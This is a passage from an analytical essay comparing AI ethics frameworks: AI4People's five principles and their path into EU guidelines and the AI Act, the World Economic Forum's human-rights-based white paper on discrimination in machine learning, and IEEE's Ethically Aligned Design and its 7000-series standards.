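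The ACLU's Esha Bhandari took a position between these views when the Partnership released its guidance on foundation models. Bhandari called it "a critical contribution to public discussion" but said "we urgently need updated regulation" of harms that automated systems already cause. That assessment seems right for the guidance as a whole, which is useful to companies that want to behave well but does little to constrain others.

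In July 2026 the Partnership on AI (2026) announced a Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations will record what they are doing about responsible AI, and an annual report to assess the results. The hub will open to the public in spring 2027. Rebecca Finlay, the Partnership's chief executive, said that the field "does not lack principles" but does lack "proof", which is also a fair description of the Partnership's own tenets. Participation in the hub is voluntary and organisations describe their own actions, progress and outcomes, so a company with something to hide can stay out. The project's usefulness will depend largely on whether the annual report draws on other evidence and names the companies that fall short.

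## AI4People's five principles

In November 2018 AI4People condensed the Partnership's tenets and the principles from five other documents into five principles. Its paper also makes 20 recommendations, many of them to governments. They include a European regulator for AI and compulsory insurance. IBM's and Google's lists contain no similar proposals.

Atomium-EISMD, a Brussels non-profit that brings together universities, businesses and policy makers, set up AI4People as a forum on how AI affects society. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher and then a fellow of Exeter College, Oxford, chaired its scientific committee. The college described a three-year plan that would involve the European Commission, the European Parliament, industry, civil society organisations and the media.

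Most of the committee's members were academics, but it also included IBM's Rossi, Monica Beltrametti of the internet company Naver, and Patrice Chazerand of Digital Europe, a technology trade association. Floridi disclosed funding from Facebook and Google in a follow-up paper, *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019). There is little sign that these industry ties softened the recommendations, which included a new regulator and compulsory insurance that would have cost such companies money.

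### How 47 principles became five

| Source | Date | Principles counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asilomar AI Principles | January 2017 | 18 of 23 |
| Montreal Declaration, from a forum at the University of Montreal | November 2017 | 7 |
| IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, Version 2 | December 2017 | 5 |
| Statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission | March 2018 | 9 |
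| Report of the House of Lords committee on AI | April 2018 | 5 |
| Tenets of the Partnership on AI | September 2016 | 3 of 8 |

These add up to the 47 principles that Floridi and colleagues reported. Floridi and Cowls said they chose recent documents about AI and society as a whole, from reputable multi-stakeholder organisations with at least national scope, which ruled out companies' own lists, such as IBM's. They acknowledged that every document came from a Western democracy or an initiative with global scope, and that the framework would benefit from other perspectives, particularly China's.

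The committee left out Asilomar's five "research issues", including the principle on race avoidance, because they concern the practicalities of developing AI. It also left out five tenets it took to be the Partnership's internal objectives. One of these was the tenet on accountability, which is strange because the committee went on to make accountability half of a new principle.

The committee then sorted the principles under headings, mostly taken from medical ethics. One was autonomy, which in medicine means a patient's right to decide on their own treatment. People who use AI willingly give up some decisions, so the committee redefined autonomy as the power to choose which decisions to hand over and to take them back later, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. Asilomar's principle that humans should choose whether to delegate decisions to AI fits this definition well, and the committee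 put it under autonomy.

Privacy was harder to place. Asilomar's principle 12 gives people a right to control the data they generate, and the committee put privacy under non-maleficence, the duty to do no harm. But it also described privacy as control over how personal data is used, which seems to fit autonomy at least as well, so privacy could reasonably have gone there instead. If a hospital shares its patients' records without asking and nobody suffers for it, the patients have lost control of their data, but it is hard to say how they were harmed.

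Floridi and colleagues called the overlap between the six documents "impressive and reassuring". A table in the follow-up paper marks 27 of 30 possible matches between documents and principles. The three gaps are autonomy in the Partnership's tenets, and autonomy and justice in the IEEE draft. The score is less impressive than it looks, because almost any principle that people would publish fits under "do good" or "do no harm".

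### The case for explicability

Beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence, autonomy and justice come from a textbook of medical ethics by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. The committee chose medical ethics because it thought this was the branch of applied ethics closest to the ethics of digital technology. In medicine, justice is mostly about who gets scarce treatment. For AI, the committee used the principle to cover discrimination, the sharing of benefits and the protection of institutions such as social insurance.

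The committee added explicability because it thought the analogy with medicine was imperfect. It is clear in a hospital who is the doctor and who is the patient, but a small number of people design AI systems that change almost everyone else's life, and even experts often cannot see how those systems work. Explicability therefore requires answers to both "how does it work?" and "who is responsible for the way it works?"

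Floridi and colleagues argued that the other four principles depend on explicability. Consider a bank that uses software to decide on loans. Without some understanding of the software, nobody can tell whether it is helping or harming applicants, so the bank cannot ensure beneficence or non-maleficence. Autonomy requires the bank's managers to make an informed choice to delegate the decisions, so they need to know how the software would decide in their place. Justice requires someone to answer for a wrongful refusal, which is difficult if nobody knows why it happened.

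The committee's quotations do not quite support its claim that all six documents refer to both understanding AI and holding it to account. The IEEE draft is the only one for which it quoted terms for both, "transparency" and "accountability". It quoted only "intelligibility" for the House of Lords and nothing for the Montreal Declaration. Joining the two demands looks more like AI4People's own idea than something it found in its sources.

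### Is explicability a principle?

One objection to the argument for explicability is that if people need explanations to avoid harm, make informed choices and treat each other justly, then explicability is a means to the other four principles rather than a fifth. Some writers on medical AI have argued that the original four already include it. A doctor who respects a patient's autonomy has to explain the treatment, because a patient who does not understand it cannot give informed consent.

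Robbins (2019) argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, not on who or what made it. A refused loan calls for a reason whether software or a clerk refused it, while a song recommendation doesn't need one. This is an argument against a principle that covers all AI, but it applies less to AI4People's recommendation to provide explanations for "socially significant decisions".

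The "catch" in Robbins's title is that an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which reasons are acceptable. On this argument, a bank that knows missed payments are a good reason to refuse a loan and a postcode is a bad one could write those rules into ordinary software and would not need machine learning. I don't think this follows. The bank may know that missed payments should count without knowing how much weight to give them, and machine learning can estimate that from past loans. An applicant can also spot an unacceptable reason without a full list of acceptable ones.

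*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence in medicine* offers a better defence than the committee's own. Principles in medical ethics were always meant to sit midway between general moral theories and the practical needs of medicine. Explicability can do the same by connecting the technical demands on an AI system with the ethical reasons for them. The article also considers why AI should meet a demand that clinicians do not, and answers that people's social environment can explain their decisions. That is only partly convincing, since a prejudiced loan officer can cite the bank's rules to hide the real reason for a refusal.

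On this defence, explicability can be a principle even though its value lies in what it makes possible, so much of the dispute is about what to call a principle. The more practical weakness is that explicability covers both explanation and accountability, and an organisation can provide one without the other. The bank might give every applicant a clear reason and still answer to nobody, or it might answer to a regulator for decisions that nobody can explain. In either case it can claim to have made a start on explicability, so it helps to assess explanations and accountability separately.

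### The action points and the need for new law

AI4People's 20 action points list things for policy makers and others to assess, develop, incentivise or support. Seven are most relevant to the four questions. Work on most of these could start without a new law, but the strongest require legislation.

| Question | Action point | Does it need a legislature? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanations | 4: frameworks that let people get a "factual, direct, and clear explanation" | Only to make the explanation a right |
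| Explanations | 5: procedures for examining algorithmic decisions in court | Mostly, since parties may have to disclose secrets |
| Bias | 6: audits that look for unfair bias and other unwanted effects | Only to make audits compulsory |
| Accountability | 1: an assessment of whether courts can redress harm from AI | No |
| Accountability | 7: a redress process, possibly with an ombudsperson and compulsory insurance | Yes, for insurance and for an ombudsperson with legal powers |
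| Accountability | 9: an EU agency to evaluate and supervise AI products | Yes |
| Accountability | 19: ethics review boards inside companies | Only to make them compulsory |

Action point 5 covers how to explain systems that companies may have good reasons to keep secret. The committee suggested disclosure in some cases and, where disclosure is too dangerous, technical methods such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, a bank could prove to a court that it applied the same scoring formula to every applicant without showing the court the formula.

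AI4People went further on redress than any of the four issuers already covered. It proposed an ombudsperson to have allegedly unfair systems audited, and a guided complaints process like the one for requesting government documents. Sellers of certain kinds of AI would also have to carry liability insurance. Insurers would charge more to cover products that often go wrong, which would raise those products' prices. In a footnote, the committee recommended starting from a Roman legal maxim that whoever benefits from a situation must also bear its disadvantages. Under that rule, a bank that saves money by automating its lending would also pay for the mistakes the system makes.

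The proposed agency would resemble the European Medicines Agency. It would evaluate AI products scientifically, and some organisations would have to report problems after release, as already happens with drugs. This would make companies answer to an outside body, which neither IBM's ethics board nor Google's launch reviews can do.

None of the 20 action points deals with who owns personal data or who may use it. The committee may have thought this unnecessary, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation had taken effect in May 2018.

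### Influence on the EU's 2019 guidelines

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to the High-Level Expert Group on AI to write ethics guidelines. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) came out on 18 December, about three weeks after AI4People's paper. It includes all five principles and credits AI4People, which had "proposed and justified" them. This endorsement was not independent, because Floridi sat on the group and, according to Atomium-EISMD, so did many other members of AI4People's committee.

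More than 500 people and organisations commented on the draft, and the final version of April 2019 has four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. It drops beneficence as a principle but keeps part of it in a requirement on the well-being of society and the environment. Floridi and Cowls wrote that the guidelines "largely adopted" AI4People's framework. The AI4People Institute, as the forum now calls itself, says that the expert group "fully adopted" it, which is true only of the draft.

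AI4People was also not the only influence on the expert group. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, recalls in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that its first theoretical input was the statement by the European Group on Ethics, one of AI4People's six sources. The paper mentions AI4People only in a footnote, next to Asilomar, Montreal and the Partnership.

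The final guidelines turn the four principles into seven requirements. They split explicability into two of these, transparency (which includes explainability) and accountability (which includes audits and redress). Other requirements cover unfair bias and the handling of data, so the guidelines address all four questions. In July 2020 the group followed them with a voluntary self-assessment checklist for organisations, which the European Commission describes as a practical tool for developers and users of AI.

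### What reached the AI Act

The Commission proposed a binding law, the AI Act, in 2021, and the EU published the final text in July 2024. The Act's preamble, which is not binding on its own, restates the seven requirements. The binding rules depend on how much risk a use of AI creates, an approach that takes little from the five principles.

Reasoning similar to that behind explicability appears on the European Commission's *AI Act* page, which justifies the law partly on the ground that people often cannot find out why a system made a decision, and so cannot tell whether it treated someone unfairly. Credit scoring that can deny someone a loan counts as high-risk under the Act. The 2024 text also gives people significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation, which is close to what AI4People wanted from action point 4.

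Several other action points have counterparts in the Act. AI4People wanted society to decide which tasks it should not delegate to AI, and the Act now bans nine practices, such as social scoring. AI4People also proposed monitoring after release and special zones for testing AI, and the Act provides for both. These similarities are weak evidence of influence, because European product law already used post-release monitoring, as the committee's comparison with medicines shows. The Act does not require insurance or create an AI ombudsperson.

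The dates suggest that AI4People had a smaller role in the Act than the AI4People Institute claims when it places itself "at the origin of the regulatory process", though AI4People did supply some of the vocabulary. By April 2018, seven months before AI4People published its principles, the Commission had already made an "adequate ethical and legal framework" part of its AI strategy, as Smuha notes.

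Much of the Act does not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products to August 2028. Most of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on AI that generates child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

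One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They did not publish the first standard, on how AI providers manage quality, until October 2026. A provider that follows such a standard can presume it complies with the corresponding part of the law. Without one, it has to work out for itself what the law requires.

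Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that the EU mainly gained time. Raposo, a legal scholar, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and objects that legislators postponed those demands without reducing them. The postponement matters more to a refused loan applicant, because the Act's main duties on credit scoring will start to apply nine years after AI4People asked for explanations and redress.

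### AI4People's later work

AI4People has since published mostly for organisations that have to put principles into practice. In 2019 it issued 14 priority actions on governance, then appointed committees to adapt its ideas to industries including banking, insurance and healthcare. A later guideline on "ethics by design" covers how to build ethical requirements into a system from the start. According to WU Vienna's *AI4People Institute*, the guideline relies on an international standard that the IEEE helped to produce.

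Burkhard Schafer, a member of the original committee, now chairs it. The AI4People Institute's *AI4People Summit Program* also lists a deputy director of the AI Office, the Commission department that helps to enforce the Act, among the speakers at a meeting in December 2025. There AI4People presented a "playbook" of practical steps and exercises that organisations can scale to the risks of their systems. It describes the playbook as a beta version that goes "beyond regulatory compliance". Organisations can choose whether to use this playbook, AI4People's newest work, whereas its 2018 paper proposed that a regulator supervise them.

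## The World Economic Forum's guidance on AI

The World Economic Forum has no single list of AI principles. It publishes guidance on one problem at a time, through expert councils and alliances whose members change, so anyone who refers to "the Forum's principles" has to say which document they mean. Comparisons tend to use the March 2018 white paper *How to Prevent Discriminatory Outcomes in Machine Learning*. It is the only Forum document among the 84 that Jobin, Ienca and Vayena analysed in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and they drew on its executive summary. They also cite a Forum report on AI and the environment but don't count it as a guideline. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* lists two Forum texts, the white paper and a 2020 framework for facial recognition.

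AlgorithmWatch labels both of these "recommendation", as it does the texts from AI4People and the IEEE. It labels the lists from IBM, Google, Asilomar and the Partnership on AI "voluntary commitment". In the white paper, the Forum tells companies what they should do and promises nothing about its own conduct. This probably made it easier for the Forum to ask for a lot, since it would not have to follow the recommendations itself.

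### The authors and the human rights basis

The white paper came from the Forum's Global Future Council on Human Rights for 2016–2018, a group of academics, civil society representatives and industry experts. The council's co-chairs were Erica Kochi, who co-founded the innovation unit at UNICEF, the United Nations (UN) children's agency, and Mike Posner, a professor of ethics and finance at New York University (World Economic Forum, 2018). The council interviewed people from industry, universities and human rights organisations over several months.

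The council based its recommendations on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *White paper outlines recommendations on how to apply UN Guiding Principles*. Under those principles, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, governments must protect human rights, companies should respect them even where the law is weak, and people whose rights a company has harmed should have a remedy. Companies should also carry out "due diligence", which means looking for the harm they might do before they do it. The white paper applies this to machine learning, the kind of AI that finds patterns in data to make predictions. It recommends that companies identify the risks to human rights, act to prevent or reduce them, and be open about what they have done.

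This background explains why redress is one of only four principles in the Forum's paper, while neither Asilomar's 23 nor the Partnership's eight include it. It also explains why the extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New report outlines recommendations on integrating human rights into machine learning* call the fourth principle "Access to Remedy", the UN's term, while the Forum's press release calls it "access to redress".

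Because the council started from human rights, it also wrote about discrimination, which Jobin and colleagues found that private-sector documents mention much less often than fairness or bias. Discrimination happens to people and is often illegal, while a dataset can be biased without having hurt anyone yet.

### What the four principles ask of a company

The fullest summary of the principles is by OpenGov Asia, a news site on government technology.

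| Principle | What the company should do |
| --- | --- |
| Active inclusion | Seek varied input when designing a system, especially on the norms and values of the people it will affect |
| Fairness | Decide which definition of fairness suits the use, then give it priority in the system's design and in the measures used to evaluate it |
| Right to understanding | Disclose that a system takes part in decisions affecting people's rights, and make its decisions explainable |
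| Access to redress | Give people affected by unequal results a visible way to complain, and put discriminatory results right promptly |

One example in the paper is a hiring system that learns from a company's past promotions and predicts that women will make worse employees. Suppose the company promoted 30 of every 100 men it hired and 15 of every 100 women, because managers favoured men. It then trains a system to predict which applicants would be promoted. Given 100 men and 100 equally able women, the system might repeat this pattern and shortlist 30 men and 15 women.

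Active inclusion comes first because the engineers may see nothing wrong with a system whose predictions match the company's records. Women who work there could tell the engineers that managers passed them over, so promotion is a poor measure of ability. The white paper points out that small teams of similar people, mostly men, develop nearly all such systems, which makes it less likely that anyone will raise this objection.

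The company then has to choose a definition of fairness. It could require the system to shortlist men and women at the same rate, in which case a shortlist of 30 men and 15 women fails. Or it could require that men and women who would do the job equally well have the same chance of being shortlisted, which sounds better but needs a measure of who would do the job well. If the company uses promotions as that measure, the system passes, because it has shortlisted exactly the 30 men and 15 women whom the old managers would have promoted. The fairness principle doesn't rule out this mistake, and the company will avoid it only if it has taken active inclusion seriously.

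Under the right to understanding, the company tells applicants that software helped to assess them. It must also be able to give an explanation that is "understandable to end users and reviewable by a competent human authority". Asilomar's principle on judicial transparency has similar wording, but the Forum's version covers any decision that affects individual rights. If a system's decisions cannot be explained and human rights are at stake, those in charge "must question" whether to use it. This requirement is stronger than anything in IBM's or Google's 2018 lists, though a company could still use the system after questioning it.

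A medical example shows why someone competent has to see a system's explanation of its recommendation. In *How To Make Machine Learning More Human*, Sinha retells the white paper's account of a system at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center that predicted which pneumonia patients were at low risk and could go home. It recommended sending home patients with asthma because few of them had developed complications. Doctors knew that these patients had done well only because they were routinely put in intensive care. A patient told "you have asthma, so your risk is low" might have been puzzled, but a doctor would have seen the error at once.

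Finally, the company gives a rejected applicant a visible way to challenge the result and handles the complaint promptly, perhaps by having someone reassess her application without the system's score. This principle is narrower than Google's 2018 promise of "appeal", because it concerns discriminatory results. The loan applicant whom the bank refused over a namesake's missed payments was harmed by a mistake rather than discrimination, so it is unclear whether this principle would help. The right to understanding would help, since the applicant could at least discover the mistake.

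### Audits and the limits of individual complaints

A woman rejected by a hiring system usually cannot tell that it disadvantages women. She knows that it turned her down, but she would need every applicant's results to see that it shortlisted twice as many men as women.

The white paper recommends that companies, starting with large multinationals, carry out the principles by monitoring their systems, working with certified outside auditors, and publishing the audit results together with their own response. On the four-grade scale used here, this counts as a requirement that an outsider can check, and none of the lists from IBM, Google, Asilomar or the Partnership includes one as strong on bias. But a Forum council's recommendation does not commit any company to meet it.

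Audits also faced a practical obstacle in 2018, because auditors need standards to audit against. The white paper only proposed that companies and others agree on common standards for judging whether training data is adequate. Kochi wrote in Quartz the week the paper was published that the Partnership on AI, the IEEE and several other groups had begun work on standards for fairness.

The white paper lists five ways a company can build discrimination into a system even when the data is good, including choosing the wrong model, leaving out human oversight, and discriminating on purpose. Kochi (2018), in *Why We Need Machines to Learn to Avoid Discrimination*, gives the example of an engineer in India whose mortgage system gives more weight to income than to whether applicants have paid on time. The system would score women lower because they earn less, even if they were better at repaying.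 The data could be entirely correct, but the engineer has chosen to predict who earns the most when the bank needs to know who will repay.

Kochi also thought that most publicity about discriminatory systems concerned Europe and the United States. *This is how we can teach machines not to discriminate* gives the example of Indonesia, where the ten leading universities are all on Java and draw most of their students from there. An employer whose system favours graduates of leading universities may therefore exclude people from poorer islands such as Papua without using any information about ethnicity. According to the white paper, the risks are higher in low- and middle-income countries, which often have deeper inequalities, less training data and weaker regulation. AI4People's six sources, by contrast, were either Western or global in scope.

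### What the white paper says about data

The council acknowledged that machine learning has implications for "the right to privacy", but focused on discrimination because of growing evidence that it mattered to many kinds of business. Jobin and colleagues cite the paper when discussing discrimination, auditing and redress, but not privacy.

Consent may be an exception. According to Sinha, active inclusion also means that people must consent before a system uses their personal data, or sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity, to make decisions. OpenGov Asia's summary of the principle does not include this requirement. If Sinha is right, the white paper goes further on consent than IBM's 2018 promises to its clients, but it has nothing comparable to IBM's detailed commitments on who owns data and when governments may see it.

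A consent rule could also make discrimination harder to prevent. The white paper warns that training data may leave out people who opt out of sharing their data, and that a system may then unfairly exclude them, as it may exclude rural loan applicants. Jobin and colleagues describe the same conflict across AI guidelines, between calls for larger, more varied datasets and calls to give people more control over their data. IBM put variety first when it used Flickr photographs for Diversity in Faces. The Forum's four principles offer no way to settle such conflicts, though one of them, active inclusion, might have required IBM to ask some of the people in the pictures.

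### From principles to procedures

By early 2021 the Forum thought the world had enough AI ethics principles. AIwire's *World Economic Forum Tackling Ethical AI* (2021) reports that the organisers of the Forum's AI Action Alliance, which IBM's Arvind Krishna co-chaired, counted more than 175 sets of principles and wanted to close the "implementation gap" between defining ethical standards and applying them. The Forum had already started this work in government purchasing and facial recognition.

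The Forum's 2019 purchasing guidelines were for officials who buy AI. The Forum developed them with the British government, which published its own version in 2020. Suppose a city wants software to detect benefit fraud. Under the guidelines, its officials should describe the problem instead of naming a product, assess the risks and the quality of the data before they invite bids, and ask how each supplier would make its system accountable. The city can then write its demands into the contract and refuse to pay if the supplier doesn't meet them. The officials should also keep the supplier involved after the sale, so that the city can understand and check what it has bought.

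The 2020 facial recognition framework covers managing the flow of people, for example at airport gates. In its four steps, an organisation defines its principles, designs the system according to good practice, assesses itself with a questionnaire, and has an independent body audit the result. The audit is close to what the human rights council had recommended two years earlier, but it applies to one use of one technology, which makes it much easier to specify what the auditor should look for. A second framework, on the use of facial recognition in police investigations, followed in 2021. The Forum wrote it with Interpol, the Dutch police and a UN research institute on crime, and revised it in 2022 after several police forces had tried it.

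A framework for responsible police use of facial recognition assumes that the police will use the technology. It can set out how to do so more carefully, for instance by having a trained person check each match, but it cannot satisfy organisations such as Access Now, which wanted a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance.

In 2018 the Forum asked companies to provide redress. *Pathways to Digital Justice* (2021), by another group of the Forum's councils, is instead meant to guide policy, in the hope that "legal and judicial systems" will build in ways for people to seek redress for harm from data. This is a sensible correction, since a company that decides complaints against its own hiring system has an interest in rejecting them. Guidance from another council, of 24 AI experts, identifies six functions within an organisation that contribute to fairness and sets out the responsibilities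 and training for each.

After ChatGPT appeared, the Forum turned to generative AI. It published 30 recommendations in June 2023, named after the Presidio, the San Francisco site of its April meeting, and set up the AI Governance Alliance. In January 2024 the alliance issued three papers, which Schellman's *WEF AI Governance Alliance Briefing Papers* lists. One is a framework for making generative models safe, another is about international governance, and the third is called "Unlocking Value from Generative AI". The alliance's 2025 playbook on responsible AI is also largely for organisations that want to use AI. It contains nine "plays", such as appointing people to lead AI governance and giving them incentives to do it well. These documents cover far more of what a company has to do than the 2018 paper did, but the rejected applicant is much less prominent in them.

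### The Forum as a convener, and its corporate members

The case for the Forum is that it can bring together people who would otherwise act separately. The World Economic Forum's *Global Future Councils* describes a network of around 600 members from business, government, international organisations, universities and civil society. The purchasing guidelines required governments that buy AI and people who know how companies sell it, and the police framework required police forces willing to test it. Neither document would have had much credibility if IBM or Google had produced it alone.

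Critics object that large companies fund much of the Forum through membership and partnership fees, and that the Forum chooses whom to invite. In 2019 hundreds of civil society groups asked the UN to end a partnership agreement with the Forum, arguing that it gave corporations privileged access to public policy making. As with the Partnership on AI, the concern about the Forum's AI work is more that companies influence which questions it asks than that they dictate the wording of its guidance.

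In comparisons of AI principles, Jobin and colleagues class the Forum as a non-profit or charity, AlgorithmWatch puts it under civil society, and the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, groups it with non-profits and professional associations. The Foundation's article also reports research finding that non-governmental organisations write their guidelines with more participation and engage more with law, while companies prefer problems with technical solutions. The Forum is formally a non-profit, but treating its papers as civil society's views would make companies and their critics seem to agree more than they do.

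The 2018 white paper fits the criticism only in part. It says that regulation tends to lag behind technology and, in Sinha's account, calls for more active self-governance by companies, which would suit a company hoping to avoid regulation. AI4People proposed a European regulator only eight months later. But the white paper also tells companies to publish outside audits of their systems and to reconsider using systems they cannot explain, which a paper written to please them would be unlikely to do. Its human rights co-chairs may have had more influence on the text than the Forum's members did. The best evidence of whether those members followed the advice would be how many of them now publish the audits.

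## IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design and the standards that followed

The World Economic Forum's proposed auditors lacked standards in 2018, and the IEEE was well placed to supply them. Tech Monitor calls the IEEE "the world's largest technical professional organisation", and the IEEE's standards association has long experience of getting engineers from rival companies to agree on a specification. The IEEE published its principles for AI in *Ethically Aligned Design*, and since 2020 it has turned some of them into standards.

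### Two drafts and a First Edition

The IEEE launched its Global Initiative on the ethics of these systems in April 2016, according to Horizon Digital Economy Research's *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!*. By December its committees had written a first draft in eight sections, each listing ethical issues and "candidate recommendations" for public comment.

The December 2017 second draft had five general principles. Winfield points out that the IEEE phrased these as questions or concerns (for example, "How can we ensure that A/IS are transparent?") rather than as rules. A/IS stands for "autonomous and intelligent systems". According to the outline of the draft at Explore AI Ethics (2017), the IEEE prefers this term to "AI", which it considers vague, and chose it to cover both robotics and machine learning.

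In the First Edition of March 2019, the IEEE turned the questions into imperatives and added three principles, on data agency, effectiveness and competence. Tech Monitor reported that thousands of experts had contributed to the 294-page document, which itself mentions only hundreds. The First Edition omits three chapters that were not ready in time. One was on virtual and augmented reality. Another was on autonomous weapons, the subject that divided Google from its employees, and the third was on the safety of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, which the last part of the Asilomar list covers.

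### The eight principles and the four questions

| Principle | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Human rights | Systems respect, promote and protect "internationally recognized human rights" |
| Well-being | Creators make human well-being "a primary success criterion for development" |
| Data agency | People can "access and securely share their data" and keep control of their identity |
| Effectiveness | Creators and operators give evidence that a system works and suits its purpose |
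| Transparency | The basis of a particular decision "should always be discoverable" |
| Accountability | Systems provide "an unambiguous rationale" for decisions |
| Awareness of misuse | Creators guard against "all potential misuses and risks" |
| Competence | Creators specify the knowledge and skill that safe operation needs, and operators "adhere to" it |

Seven of the eight principles use "shall", which in an IEEE standard marks a requirement. The transparency principle uses "should", which marks a recommendation, although one of the most precise standards in the series later covered transparency.

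Two of the principles are about explanations. The transparency principle covers every decision, whereas IBM's 2018 list required explanations only for "important decisions" and Asilomar's only for harm and court cases. The IEEE principle does not specify who must be able to discover the reason for a decision, but the commentary names five groups with different needs. For example, users need to know what a system is doing and why, while certifiers need to see its processes and input data. The committee suggested giving household robots a "why-did-you-do-that button".

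The accountability principle is also about explanations, despite its name. A bank's software could clearly explain why it refused a loan without anyone at the bank having to answer for the refusal. Ethically Aligned Design covers accountability in this stricter sense in the recommendations below the principle. It recommends that legislatures and courts clarify who is liable, where possible before systems come into use. It also proposes registers where people can always find out who is legally responsible for a system. Creators and operators would record the system's intended use, training data, algorithms and the goals it optimises. Even a complete register would only show a refused applicant whom to complain to, and none of the eight principles includes a commitment to redress.

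None of them mentions bias either. The commentary on competence describes bias as a fault that can "plague human decision-making" and that algorithms may avoid. The human rights principle covers discrimination indirectly, because its commentary cites treaties such as the convention on discrimination against women. A later chapter says designers should consider how their own cultural assumptions bias what they build. This is little coverage for a document of almost 300 pages, but the IEEE was already working on a separate standard for bias.

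### Data agency

Data agency is the most distinctive idea in *Ethically Aligned Design*. The IEEE called digital consent "a misnomer in its current manifestation", because companies write long terms to protect themselves and people click through them to get the service. It wanted people to set the terms themselves, in three steps it called create, curate and control.

First, people would *create* their own conditions for the use of their data, in a form that computers can read. They would then *curate* a software agent that applies these conditions, much as an ad blocker stops certain programs from reaching a user's data. Finally, identity services would let them *control* what they reveal, so that a shop could learn that a customer is over 18 without learning who they are.

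Suppose a bank wants to see a loan applicant's account statements. Today the applicant accepts the bank's terms, which may allow it to use the statements for marketing. An agent would instead offer the statements for the credit decision only, and withdraw permission if it detected the bank using them to sell insurance. The IEEE's own example is a medical record. Most people would share all of it with their spouse but only some general health information with their gym, and the gym would not want the liability of storing cancer records.

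Asilomar's principle 12 had already given people a right to "access, manage and control" the data they generate. The IEEE added an account of how they might exercise such a right, but it depends on the other side accepting the agent's terms. A bank can turn away applicants whose agents withhold information it wants. The IEEE would let people override their agents if they decide a service is worth the conditions, and an applicant who badly needs a loan will probably do so, accepting the bank's terms again. The IEEE did recommend that institutions let people bring their own agents. It also argued that people who broadcast their terms in public could at least show that they did not want to be tracked, even if nobody honoured those terms, though this would only be a protest and would not give them control.

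### From principles to standards

The First Edition lists 14 standards projects that the work had inspired. *IEEE 7010* (2020), a paper about the well-being standard, mentions others on empathy, fail-safe design and the trustworthiness of news. Four standards are most relevant to the four questions.

| Standard | Published | What an organisation does | Evidence it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
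| 7000, ethical design | 2021 | Finds out which values matter to the people a system affects, ranks them and turns them into design requirements | A register of values, with the requirements that follow from each |
| 7001, transparency | March 2022 | Gives defined kinds of information to five groups of people | A level for each group, with the evidence for it |
| 7002, data privacy | 2022 | Builds privacy into the engineering of anything that uses personal data | Privacy impact assessments and checklists |
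| 7003, algorithmic bias | January 2025 | Identifies the people affected, tests for bias and sets limits on where the system may be used | A "bias profile" |

The IEEE adds the year of approval to each number, so 7001-2021 came out in 2022 and 7003-2024 in 2025.

A bank that follows IEEE 7000 for its lending software would start by asking applicants, staff and perhaps a debt charity what matters to them. If they say "dignity", the bank has to turn that into something engineers can build, such as a rule that every refusal must include a reason. An auditor can then trace the rule back to the value. The standard leaves the ranking of values to the bank, so a bank that puts speed above dignity can still follow it, but the ranking will be on record.

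The 7002 standard covers the personal data of employees, customers and other outside users, according to the project summary in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020). A privacy impact assessment should reveal before launch that the bank plans to reuse loan applicants' statements for marketing. This falls well short of data agency, since the bank still decides what to do about it. The IEEE started two other projects, P7006 and P7012, to specify the personal agent and the machine-readable terms.

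The bias standard took seven years to develop and, according to IEEE (2025), includes criteria for choosing the data used to check for bias. It also includes guidelines for setting and communicating the limits within which a system has been shown to work. A bank that had tested its software only on city dwellers would have to warn against relying on it for rural applicants. This addresses the World Economic Forum's example of a lending system trained mostly on records from cities.

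The IEEE 7003 working group distinguishes "productive bias", which guides a system's decisions, from "harmful bias", which contributes to inequality. This is close to the distinction used here between bias and unfair bias. It does not settle hard cases such as income, which helps predict repayment but also reflects past discrimination. The bank would have to record in the bias profile how it decided such cases.

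### A care robot under the transparency standard

The 7001 standard has the clearest tests. Its purpose is to set "measurable, testable levels of transparency", according to AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022). *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper on the draft by several of the standard's drafters, explains that each of five groups has its own scale from 0 to 5, and that a tester only checks whether the feature that a level requires is present.

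The table applies the draft's levels for users and for accident investigators to the example of a robot that fetches things and gives medicine reminders in an old woman's home.

| Level | For the woman and her carers | For accident investigators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of what happened around the robot before and during an accident |
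| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation of the same information | A log, with dates and times, of what its sensors detected, what users told it to do and how it moved |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | The same log in an open or industry format, with the robot's main decisions |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if … ?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

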